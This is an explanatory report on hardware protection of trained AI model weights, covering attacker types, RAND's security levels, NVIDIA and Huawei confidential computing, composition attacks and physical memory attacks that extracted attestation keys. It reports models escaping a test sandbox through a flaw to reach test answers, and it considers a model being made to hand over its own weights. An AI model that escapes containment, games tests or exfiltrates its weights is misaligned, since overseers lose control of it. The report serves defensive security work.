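# Protecting trained AI model weights with hardware: copy prevention, tamper resistance and limits on running copies

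## What has to be protected, and from whom?

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a developer's computers adjust during training until the model does its task well. The weights and the model's architecture (the plan for combining them) are enough to run it. Hardware protection of weights is the attempt to build chips, servers and enclosures that can use the weights without letting anyone steal them. It concerns only closed models, because guarding one copy achieves nothing once the developer has published the weights.

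The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with one trillion weights takes up 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte (1 TB), at one byte per weight, 2 TB at two bytes, and 500 gigabytes (GB) at half a byte. The one-terabyte version, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, is the running example in the rest of this report.

Stealing a model's weights is attractive because training a model costs far more than running it. The American research organisation RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which shaped most later work, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). At that price, GPT-4's training budget would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief with the weights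 needs only chips and the architecture to run the model, and RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The thief also escapes the developer's controls. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that an adversary could remove a model's safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted version.

How often model weights have been stolen depends on what counts as theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Nobody can take back a leaked file, which is a large part of the case for preventing copying in the first place.

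### Where the weights are readable

In an ordinary server, the weights start out encrypted on a storage drive. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a short secret number, can unscramble it. When an operator starts the model, the server fetches the file, often over the data center's network, where it is also encrypted, and decrypts it into host memory, the general-purpose memory beside the server's main processor. The weights then cross a link to the accelerators, chips such as GPUs that are built for AI arithmetic. Each accelerator holds its share in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaged beside its processor. During a calculation, small blocks of weights move from HBM into memory on the processor itself and then to the arithmetic units, which multiply them by numbers representing the user's text.

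One accelerator cannot hold the example model's terabyte of weights. If each had 192 GB of HBM, it would take six. An operator would more likely use a server with eight, which would have 1,536 GB in total, and use the remaining third or so for the working data of users' conversations. The links between accelerators mostly carry intermediate results, but operators may also send weights over them while loading the model.

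The usual protections encrypt weights on the drive (encryption at rest) and on the network (encryption in transit). They end at host memory, where the weights have to be decrypted because arithmetic on numbers encrypted this way gives meaningless results. Special forms of encryption allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but they require much more computation.

Ordinary software also can't decrypt the weights just for the instant of use. To produce a token, the accelerators make a full pass through the model, and in the simplest designs every pass uses every weight. They therefore read the whole terabyte again for each token, or for each batch of tokens computed together. Decrypting at that rate requires dedicated circuits. Without them, readable weights stay in HBM for as long as the model is in service. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in accelerator memory, points out that a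 deployed model's weights stay the same across millions of requests. An attacker therefore has plenty of time to copy them and needs to succeed only once.

### Keys, roots of trust and attestation

Once a terabyte of weights is encrypted, anyone who has the file still needs the key to read it, and that key is typically only 32 bytes long. The developer can store and ship the encrypted file fairly freely, provided that the key goes only to machines that will not reveal the key or the decrypted weights. The hard part is identifying those machines remotely.

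Attestation is the standard answer. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures but not to forge them. The part of the chip that holds the secret key is the root of trust, since all of the chip's other security claims depend on it. The exchange then runs roughly as follows:

1. When the machine starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
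2. The developer's key broker, a service that holds the decryption key, sends the chip a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number together. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer.
4. The broker checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the fingerprint against a list of approved software. If both match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can open.

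Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can carry out step 3 on any computer and receive the decryption key from the broker. The scheme also depends on signatures being mathematically hard to forge, which has recently looked less certain. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that US agencies disclosed in a joint statement on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Still, a signature scheme fixed in a chip's circuits can't be updated in an afternoon, as a data center's software can, and stays in place for the life of the chip.

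### The attackers

The remote intruder is the most familiar. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models one who has already broken into a server that runs the model and found the weights there unencrypted. This intruder cannot plug in a USB drive and so has to send the weights out over the server's own network. Moving them out of the system meant to hold them is exfiltration, and the sheer size of the file gives the defender a chance to notice. (A customer who trains an imitation on the model's answers, a practice called distillation, never touches the weights and poses a different problem.)

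Insiders such as researchers and engineers don't need to break in, because they already have accounts, passes and reasons to be near the weights. An insider in the data center can also copy the weights to a USB drive, which a remote intruder cannot do. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

The cloud operator is a more unusual threat because the developer has hired it. *CloakLM* describes how companies run models on rented accelerators and in shared data centers around the world. Whoever owns such a machine controls its operating system, can read its host memory and can open its case. Encryption at rest does not stop this attacker, because the attacker's own machine decrypts the weights. The main commercial defence is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's owner and operating system cannot read.

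A chip thief takes the equipment itself. HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so an accelerator pulled from a rack holds no weights by the time it reaches a workshop. But the drives still hold the encrypted weights, and the chip still holds its signing key. If the thief reconnects them and the server still passes the key broker's checks, the broker will release the decryption key and the server will run the model.

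Suppliers can tamper with hardware before the buyer receives it. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) describes a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit hidden in a device, that leaks a model's weights through a concealed radio channel. The paper demonstrates the attack in hardware with four models of different types and sizes. It targets wireless devices with AI accelerators. In a data center, a hidden circuit would need another way to send the weights out, but a circuit added at the factory would still be inside any security boundary the buyer sets up later.

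The last attacker is the model itself. Developers now give models tools, accounts and permission to run code on internal systems, which puts a model in much the same position as an intruder or an insider. Running on an accelerator would not by itself give it access to the file of its weights. In July 2026, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the production database of another company, Hugging Face. The models were looking for the answers to a test and did not try to copy themselves, but the incident shows that a model can get through the kind of software barrier that would otherwise keep it from its weights. A human insider might also hijack a well-behaved model and have it hand over its own weights, a possibility raised in Transformer's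 *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

### RAND's five capacities and five levels

These attackers differ in both position and resources. RAND sorted them by resources into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), each with a security level (SL1 to SL5) meant to stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the figures below, which are upper limits for a single operation.

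| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | No access or infrastructure | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have less money and skill but real access | SL3 |
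| OC4: standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | State resources, such as intercepted communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

RAND's experts rated how feasible 38 methods of attack are for attackers at each of these capacities. According to RAND's announcement of the study, they gave an amateur less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and the strongest states more than an 80 percent chance. Attackers below OC4 probably can't use eight of the methods, so a company that worries only about criminals doesn't need to defend against them.

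The kind of defence changes as the levels rise. SL2 is mostly good practice, such as keeping weights only on servers and keys in a proper management system. SL3 reduces the number of people with access and gives them software interfaces that make copying hard. At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the most important points. It calls for hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave the weight store, and for confidential computing, which protects data during processing by running the work in a TEE that has passed attestation. SL5 adds a completely isolated network for stored weights and eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. To make it achievable, RAND recommended developing something like a hardware security module (HSM) with an interface suited to AI models.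 An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that uses cryptographic keys but never outputs them.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels are best read as describing which attacker a defence is meant to stop, and it is much less certain whether the defence would work.

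Even so, they give a rough idea of where the leading companies are. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, but it fits with what Anthropic had already conceded. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that in an August risk report the company acknowledged that its security would not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the level required. On RAND's scale, the hardware measures begin just above where these companies seem to be.

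### Chips that would not let a model go

The idea of building such protection into AI chips predates the models that now need it. It came up at a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and a year later *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) suggested hardware that would copy a trained model off a chip only after deleting the original. Such chips, it suggested, might allow tight control over the number of AI systems of a type that would be harmful in the wrong hands or disruptive when widespread.

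Brundage and colleagues also looked to cryptography, where engineers had long built tamper-proof devices. Some of these show when someone has opened them, and others have layouts so obscure that examining the chip's workings is prohibitively difficult. They thought similar hardware could keep outsiders from working out a model's internals from the chip's emissions, and could make stolen hardware useless for duplicating an AI. But they noted that secure processors cost significantly more than ordinary ones, that they knew of none developed for AI, and that a manufacturer could undermine the security of its own chips. They listed as an open question whether anyone could or should build secure processors for AI.

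Two years later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), by a larger group with some of the same members, picked out as particularly promising a guarantee, backed by attestation, that a model will never leave a particular chip. General-purpose processors already had TEEs, but developers were moving their work to specialised accelerators that had none. Using a TEE did not always slow the work much. In one example that the group cited, training a small image-recognition network inside a processor's TEE took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, about 5 percent longer. Designing the protection afresh for every new accelerator was the greater expense, especially when a design sold in small numbers and was soon replaced.

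The 2020 guarantee also depends on the model fitting on one chip. The trillion-parameter model needs at least six, so its weights must stay inside a boundary that encloses all of those chips and the links between them, which gives an attacker more places to attack.

### Three separate goals

These proposals run together three aims that a given piece of hardware may meet or miss independently.

The most obvious guarantee is that nobody can extract the weights. The 2020 guarantee is of this type. If it holds, an intruder who controls the whole server can use the model for as long as the break-in lasts but cannot copy the weights.

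A second aim is to make stolen hardware useless. The 2018 proposal required only that the model could not be copied, but thieves who steal the eight-accelerator server can run the model without extracting the weights if the server still starts. To prevent this, the server has to lose its secrets when someone moves or opens it, or depend on a key or permission that the owner can withhold.

The third aim is that somebody knows how many copies are running, but "copy" can mean three things. A stored copy is a file of the weights. A replica is one set of weights loaded on chips and running, like the one on the eight accelerators. An instance is one of the many conversations or tasks that a replica serves at once. A thief with a single stored copy, and the key if the file is encrypted, can start as many replicas as the available chips will hold, whereas a thief with a single working server has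 only one. Counting replicas therefore depends on the first aim, preventing extraction, because a stolen file can run on chips that nobody counts. Preventing extraction is not enough to give a count, though, because a developer, or an insider with the right permissions, could load the protected weights onto a thousand servers with every chip working as designed.

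## How do today's AI chips keep weights encrypted until they are used?

Confidential computing runs a workload inside an attested TEE. NVIDIA has built it into three generations of data-center GPU: Hopper (such as the H100), Blackwell (such as the B200) and Vera Rubin, which went into production in 2026. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked using confidential computing for key AI components fourth in importance among all the security work they considered.

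Hopper and Blackwell GPUs receive weights in encrypted form but decrypt them on arrival, before they are used. The weights then sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory (HBM), where circuits keep attackers out by blocking requests from outside the chip.

### One launch, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to run the one-terabyte example model on an eight-GPU Blackwell server in someone else's data center. The developer has encrypted the file and left the decryption key with a key broker. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the GPU's part in the launch, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* covers the release of the key. Put together, the sequence is:

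1. At the factory, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU. No software or firmware ever sees this key, according to a 2026 blog post by NVIDIA.
2. When the GPU powers on, it checks that NVIDIA has signed its firmware (the low-level software that runs the device) and refuses to load anything else. It also records a fingerprint of what it loaded, which is known as measured boot.
3. The server's main processor, the CPU, starts a confidential virtual machine (VM). A VM is a computer simulated in software, and normally the hypervisor, the program that manages VMs, can read everything inside it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two CPU technologies that NVIDIA supports here, encrypt the VM's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has.
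4. The GPU driver inside the VM and the firmware on the GPU agree on a session key. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared secret over a line that others can listen to.
5. The CPU and the GPUs produce signed reports of what they are and what they are running. An attestation service compares the reports with known good values. Programs can run on the GPU only if this check succeeds.
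6. An agent inside the VM presents the evidence to the key broker and asks for the model's decryption key. If the broker is satisfied, it sends the key in a form that only this VM can open.
7. The VM fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them in its own memory.
8. The driver encrypts the weights again, this time with the session key, and places them in a "bounce buffer", a stretch of ordinary memory that the GPU can reach and the machine's owner can read. The GPU copies them from there and decrypts them into a protected region of HBM.
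9. The GPU runs the model on the readable weights and encrypts whatever it sends back. When the VM shuts down or the GPU resets, the hardware destroys the session keys.

The server therefore decrypts the weights twice, first in the VM with the developer's key and then on the GPU with the session key. Between these steps, software inside the VM handles the weights in readable form. The CPU encrypts everything it writes to the memory chips for the VM, which stops the hypervisor from reading the weights there but doesn't stop a malicious program inside the VM.

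The encryption used between the VM and the GPU, AES-GCM, also attaches a tag to each message so that the receiver can detect changes. Both ends count the messages and mix the count into the encryption, so if an attacker records a message and resends it later, it causes an error. The GPU also disables its debugging port and performance counters, and it reports only the card's health to the server's remote-management controller.

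Encryption slows loading, though not prohibitively. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 GB per second for large encrypted transfers to one B200, and in another test 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 without encryption. At these rates, if eight GPUs each load an eighth of the example model (125 GB) at the same time, loading would take between 13 and 36 seconds instead of about 2.5. This delay occurs once per launch, since the weights then stay in HBM.

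Newer hardware can skip the bounce buffer. If the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them all support the TDISP and IDE standards, the GPU can join the VM's trusted area directly and the link encrypts the traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur expected this to be faster, but the server that Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026 still used bounce buffers.

### Encrypted or only isolated

Encrypted weights are useless to someone who copies them without the key. Isolated weights are readable, and safe only for as long as the barrier around them holds. On NVIDIA's three generations the position is:

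| Where the weights are | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory | Encrypted | Encrypted | "Protected" |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink, between GPUs | Not encrypted in eight-GPU mode | Encrypted, up to 8 GPUs | Encrypted, 72 GPUs |
| HBM | Isolated | Isolated | "Protected" |
| Compute cores | Isolated | Isolated | "Protected" |

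NVIDIA's GPU generations differ most in how they protect NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs. Hopper's eight-GPU mode puts eight GPUs and four switches inside one confidential VM, but NVIDIA removed encryption from the links between them to improve performance. Although other software on the server still can't access that traffic, someone who physically tapped the links could read it, including any weights the operator was loading over NVLink.

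Blackwell has dedicated circuits to encrypt NVLink at close to full speed, but customers had to wait for them to work. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink did not show up in an eight-GPU confidential VM. Someone replied that support would come in a later release, and the user eventually confirmed that it worked with driver version 590.

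Sources disagree about whether weights stay encrypted in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Asad and Grunseid's introduction describes weights as encrypted in GPU memory. NVIDIA's white paper, the better authority on NVIDIA's chips, describes the GPU decrypting data as it enters protected memory and mentions no encryption after that. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats data in accelerator memory and compute cores as unencrypted during computation, and calls for tamper protection around both.

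For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system encrypts data on those connections. NVIDIA says the system "protects" memory and the cores' registers, which could mean that it encrypts them or only that it blocks access to them. The larger domain helps with big models. On Blackwell, a model that needs more than eight GPUs has to send data outside the encrypted NVLink group, while on Vera Rubin it could use a whole rack without leaving the security domain.

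Whether weights are encrypted or isolated matters mainly for physical attacks. NVIDIA tries to stop what Nertney and Mandakolathur call basic physical attacks, such as a probe on the link between CPU and GPU. They put sophisticated physical attacks out of scope.

### What the developer still has to trust

Chips are only part of such a system. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for the rest. Pattern Labs, an AI security company since renamed Irregular, wrote it with Anthropic, an AI developer with its own weights to protect.

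A small program called the loader runs inside the TEE. It fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model. The loader contains no secrets, so the developer, the cloud company and even customers can inspect its code. To get the model's key, the loader creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed attestation. The key management system, which acts as the key broker, checks the attestation and encrypts the model's key with that public key, so only the loader that made the request can decrypt it.

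The design allows three ways of connecting an accelerator. NVIDIA's approach uses two TEEs, one on the CPU and one on the GPU, with an encrypted channel between them. In a simpler arrangement, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the CPU passes along encrypted data that it can't read. The weakest option connects an accelerator without confidential computing to the CPU's TEE. The data then travels to the accelerator unencrypted, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn is not fully secure. They leave the links between accelerators out of scope, which is a considerable gap for a model that needs six or more accelerators.

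Much of the security depends on where the key management system runs. The cloud company's own service is convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud could use it to get the weights. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the policy that controls who may use the key, and decrypts the weights, even though every chip is working correctly. The developer can avoid this by running the system on its own machine, but then has to build it securely and check attestations correctly.

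The third choice is to run the key system inside the TEE, so that the key never exists outside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 requirements as effectively requiring this. It is awkward in practice because some TEEs have no permanent storage and would have to stay on to retain the key. For particularly dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key system offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

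Even then, the developer is trusting a lot of other people's work:

- The chip makers must have kept their signing keys secret and built the CPU and GPU without exploitable flaws.
- The loader must be free of serious bugs, and so must every software library it includes.
- The tools that turn the loader's source code into a working program must be clean, because a compromised build could add code that leaks the weights. One check is for the developer and the cloud company to build it separately and compare the results.
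- Someone must withdraw approval from old versions of the loader. Otherwise an attacker can start a version with a known flaw, pass attestation honestly and break in from there.
- The developer must deal with the readable copy of the weights left over from training, either by destroying it or by training inside a TEE in the first place.

The GPU's own software is especially hard for outsiders to check. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs how the system works from scattered, incomplete information. The GPU's kernel module was the only open-source component, and the researchers could offer only informed speculation about some of the others. They reported the security problems they found to NVIDIA.

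### Leaving the CPU out

NVIDIA's design fails if the CPU's TEE fails, because the VM on the CPU holds the model's key, decrypts the weights and controls the GPU. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell also relies on the CPU's TEE for memory isolation and for checking code, whereas under SL5 the accelerator would control both itself. Attacks on CPU TEEs are well documented, and a confidential VM contains an entire operating system that an attacker can search for bugs.

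*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) showed that an accelerator can protect model weights without trusting anything outside itself, including the CPU, the operating system and the driver. The researchers, from Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich, did this without new hardware by changing the firmware of a Huawei Ascend 910A, an AI accelerator with 32 GB of HBM.

The developer agrees on a key directly with the accelerator, whose identity is based on a root key that Huawei embeds at manufacture. The host computer then copies the encrypted weights into the accelerator's memory but cannot read them. When the host tells the accelerator to run the model, the accelerator first removes the host's access to the memory that holds the weights, the user's data and the working space. It decrypts the weights in place only after confirming that the host has lost access. It then encrypts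 the model's answer and gives the host access only to the memory that holds it.

The order of these steps makes the process safe. If the accelerator decrypted the weights first, the host could copy them before the process finished. If the host interrupts the process halfway, the confirmation never arrives and the weights stay encrypted.

Ascend-CC removes the need to trust one large component, but it still requires trust in the accelerator's firmware and Huawei's signing key. The design does not cover side-channel attacks. The weights are also readable in HBM, as on Hopper and Blackwell, so it offers no special protection against someone who can open the chip's package. Ascend-CC is a research prototype on a single card. Dhar and colleagues note that one card cannot hold a model with 70 billion parameters (weights), let alone a trillion, so the experiments do not show how to protect the links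 among many cards.

### Harmless operations that add up to a theft

Even an accelerator that runs only approved code can leak its weights if an attacker chooses the order in which the code runs. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack.

A model's work consists largely of matrix multiplication. One layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, and passes the result *y* to the next layer:

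*y* = *W x*

If *x* is 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, the result is the first column of *W*. Moving the 1 to the second position gives the second column, and so on. An attacker can get the whole table at once by multiplying *W* by the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because *W I* = *W*.

Normally this does no harm, because *y* goes through many more layers and only the final answer leaves the chip. But the accelerator also has an approved operation for copying results out. An attacker who can run the multiplication and then immediately the copy receives that layer's weights, and can do the same for every other layer. Both operations have valid signatures and work as intended. Dhar and colleagues consider a cruder attack, in which the host gives the accelerator the weights' address as the location of the output.

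Ascend-CC checks the model's whole sequence of operations. The developer computes a keyed fingerprint of the operations in their proper order. After the host chooses where in memory to put each operation, the customer whose data the model will process computes a second fingerprint that covers those addresses. The accelerator shuts out the host and then recomputes both fingerprints. If the host has added, removed, reordered or redirected an operation, the fingerprints don't match, and the accelerator stops before decrypting the weights. It also blocks copying from any memory that holds readable weights or intermediate results.

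Thiergart and colleagues found no comparable mechanism in current commercial products. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the software in the confidential VM controls what runs and when. Attestation shows that this software was the approved version when it started, but not whether someone has taken it over since. NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the things its architecture does not cover, and an intruder who exploited one could give the GPU any instructions.

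The other remedy in the SL5 draft is to merge many small operations into a few large ones (fused kernels) and verify that the large ones cannot output the weights, alone or in any combination. A developer could do this without waiting for the chip maker, but the software would be more complicated. Checking sequences requires firmware changes and is probably harder when serving software rearranges its work as requests arrive. Neither remedy has been shown to work on a model as large as those that leading companies now run.

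### What the protection costs in speed

NVIDIA says confidential computing delivers "up to 98%" of normal performance, which is a best-case figure. In NVIDIA's own table, throughput for the model Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server fell by between 1.0 and 7.5 percent, depending on the load. Asad and Grunseid, at the company Confidential.ai, ran an outside test on B200s with Intel TDX and found a much wider range.

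| Hardware | Model and workload | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 1,024 tokens in and out, 4 to 256 requests at once | 2.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| B300 server | Same model, 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out | 1.0–3.6% | NVIDIA |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out, 32 requests | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Same model, 256 tokens out | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
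| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified serving software, 16 to 64 requests | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched serving software, up to 32 requests | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training a 41-billion-weight model at 16-bit precision | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One Ascend 910A | Llama models of 7 to 13 billion weights, one request at a time | Mostly under 0.1% | Dhar and colleagues |

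Almost none of this slowdown comes from the arithmetic, which runs at normal speed. Part of it comes from sending commands from the CPU to the GPU, each of which took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and nearly 16 with it. Serving a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, took about 185 commands for each step of output, so protection added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5. Software can remove most of this added time by bundling the commands so that the GPU receives many at once.

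The 34 to 39 percent loss has a related cause. Ordinarily the GPU starts on the next token while the CPU is still reading the last one. With confidential computing on, the unmodified software made the GPU wait for the CPU to finish. Asad and Grunseid restored the overlap by moving the reading to a separate worker process. An operator who turns on the feature without updating the serving software could easily conclude that the protection itself takes up a third of the hardware's capacity.

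The slowdown from encrypted NVLink is harder to fix in software. Encryption reduced bandwidth by about 10 percent when GPUs pooled their results, and made small messages about four times slower. This is why training, which exchanges data constantly, slowed more than serving. It also explains the 14.4 percent figure, since reading a prompt involves heavy data exchange and a short answer adds little other work to dilute the slowdown.

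On an eight-GPU server, a 3 percent loss amounts to about a quarter of one GPU, which is worth far less than the weights. The larger obstacle for leading developers may be scale, because the biggest training runs use a great many servers. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between the network and GPU memory, so data going to another server must go through the CPU. They did not measure how much this reduces performance.

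*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work on Hopper that also found that transfers between CPU and GPU were an important source of delay, and that swapping models took longer in confidential mode. The slower swaps will be noticeable for a company that offers dozens of models on the same machines, but hardly for one that keeps a single model loaded for weeks.

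### Signed conditions for releasing the key

In all these designs, a key broker ultimately decides whether a remote machine should get the key. Companies have mostly had to write the rules for that decision themselves. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for these rules called the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, writes that it is meant to let developers hand models to customers who insist on using their own data centers.

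The developer signs a statement of the conditions under which a machine may decrypt the weights. The key broker then runs the usual attestation exchange with the customer's machine and checks the result against those conditions. The CPU must supply an attestation, and so must the GPU if the conditions require it. The broker also confirms that nobody has revoked the certificates. If all the checks pass, it encrypts the decryption key so that only that launch can recover it.

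The developer signs the conditions, so both sides can see exactly what they agreed to, and a broker that follows the standard can't relax them. The developer can also withdraw access later, which stops the broker from releasing the key again. However, a machine that has already loaded the weights keeps them unless its software is built to check whether access is still allowed.

OPAQUE published 91 tests with the standard, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests. They check the logic of the protocol using made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected workload in one ordinary program, where they exchange a placeholder key. Passing all 91 tests therefore doesn't show whether a real server would prevent the weights from leaking. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel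 confidential servers, but developers would still have to test the machines they plan to use.

No test of the protocol could catch an attacker who uses a signing key extracted from a chip, because the signatures would still be valid. OPAQUE acknowledges this and points to published research on physical attacks against confidential computing chips.

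## Have attackers with physical access defeated these protections?

Yes, physical attacks have defeated the protections on the server's main processor. In 2025 researchers extracted signing keys from current confidential-computing CPUs with less than $1,000 of equipment. They then passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation without breaking the GPU, while running the work with no protection. The evidence of successful attacks on accelerators themselves is weaker and comes mostly from small devices and servers without confidential computing.

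### Listening to encrypted memory

A server's host memory comes on removable modules that plug into the motherboard. In the three main 2025 attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, the attacker fits an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its slot. The interposer can observe traffic between the CPU and that module. The CPU encrypts this traffic for a TEE, so the interposer picks up only ciphertext (encrypted data), but the CPU's encryption method leaks more information than it should.

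Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail largely to deterministic encryption. On current server CPUs the ciphertext *C* depends on only three things, the memory key *K*, the physical address *A* and the data *P*:

*C* = *E*(*K*, *A*, *P*)

The same data at the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An attacker who cannot decrypt the data can still tell when an earlier value returns to an address. If the attacker can also make the protected program write known values to that address, they can record the resulting ciphertexts and use them to recognize those values later.

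These CPUs also lack replay protection, meaning they keep no record of which version of the data belongs at an address. If an attacker puts back an old ciphertext, the CPU decrypts it normally and uses the out-of-date data.

Intel's SGX is a TEE that protects one program (an enclave) instead of a whole virtual machine. The original version, for PCs, avoided the dictionary problem because its encryption changed with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave this up on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The old limit is about a two-thousandth of the size of the example model, so a cloud company would have reason to want the new one.

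A dictionary works only for data with few possible values, and weights have too many. The CPU encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks. At one byte per weight, a block holds 16 weights and has 256¹⁶ possible values, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Keys are just as random, but programs often break them into small pieces when using them, and TEE.fail exploits this.

### Three attacks in one year

Battering RAM came from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham. Its interposer both observes memory and interferes with it, by making two addresses lead to the same physical location. According to Intel, this gives the attacker read and write access to memory that SGX is supposed to protect. KU Leuven said the interposer cost less than 50 euros. The software fixes that Intel and AMD had issued for BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same team, did not stop Battering RAM.

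WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, observes memory traffic without altering it. It builds a ciphertext dictionary and can recover SGX's attestation keys. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory, but newer servers use the faster DDR5.

The WireTap researchers then extended their work to DDR5 in TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work had put the price of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. That is within the budget RAND gives its weakest class of attacker, the amateur, although an amateur would have no way of getting to the server.

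TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account in which the attack takes three minutes. A dishonest cloud operator already controls the operating system and has access to the motherboard, whereas an outside intruder might find it hard to get both.

The researchers attacked the program that signs Intel's attestations. For each signature, the program picks a new secret number *k* and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, it works through *k* a few bits at a time, fetching a precomputed value from a table in memory for each group of bits. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each table entry as the program filled the table. When the program later fetched an entry, they matched its ciphertext to one they had recorded and learned the next few bits of *k*.

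Knowing *k* is enough to find the signing key *d*, because a signature of this type satisfies

*s* = (*z* + *r d*) / *k* (mod *n*)

Here *r* and *s* are the signature, *z* is the fingerprint of the signed message and *n* is a public constant. Only *k* and *d* are secret, so whoever learns *k* can solve for *d*. Chuang and colleagues got an Intel attestation key by watching a single signing operation.

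### What one stolen key is worth

The attackers extracted the key that Intel certifies for each machine, which attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on. With it, they could sign any attestation report they chose, on any computer. The machine it came from had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a key broker that required fully patched hardware would still have accepted the forged reports.

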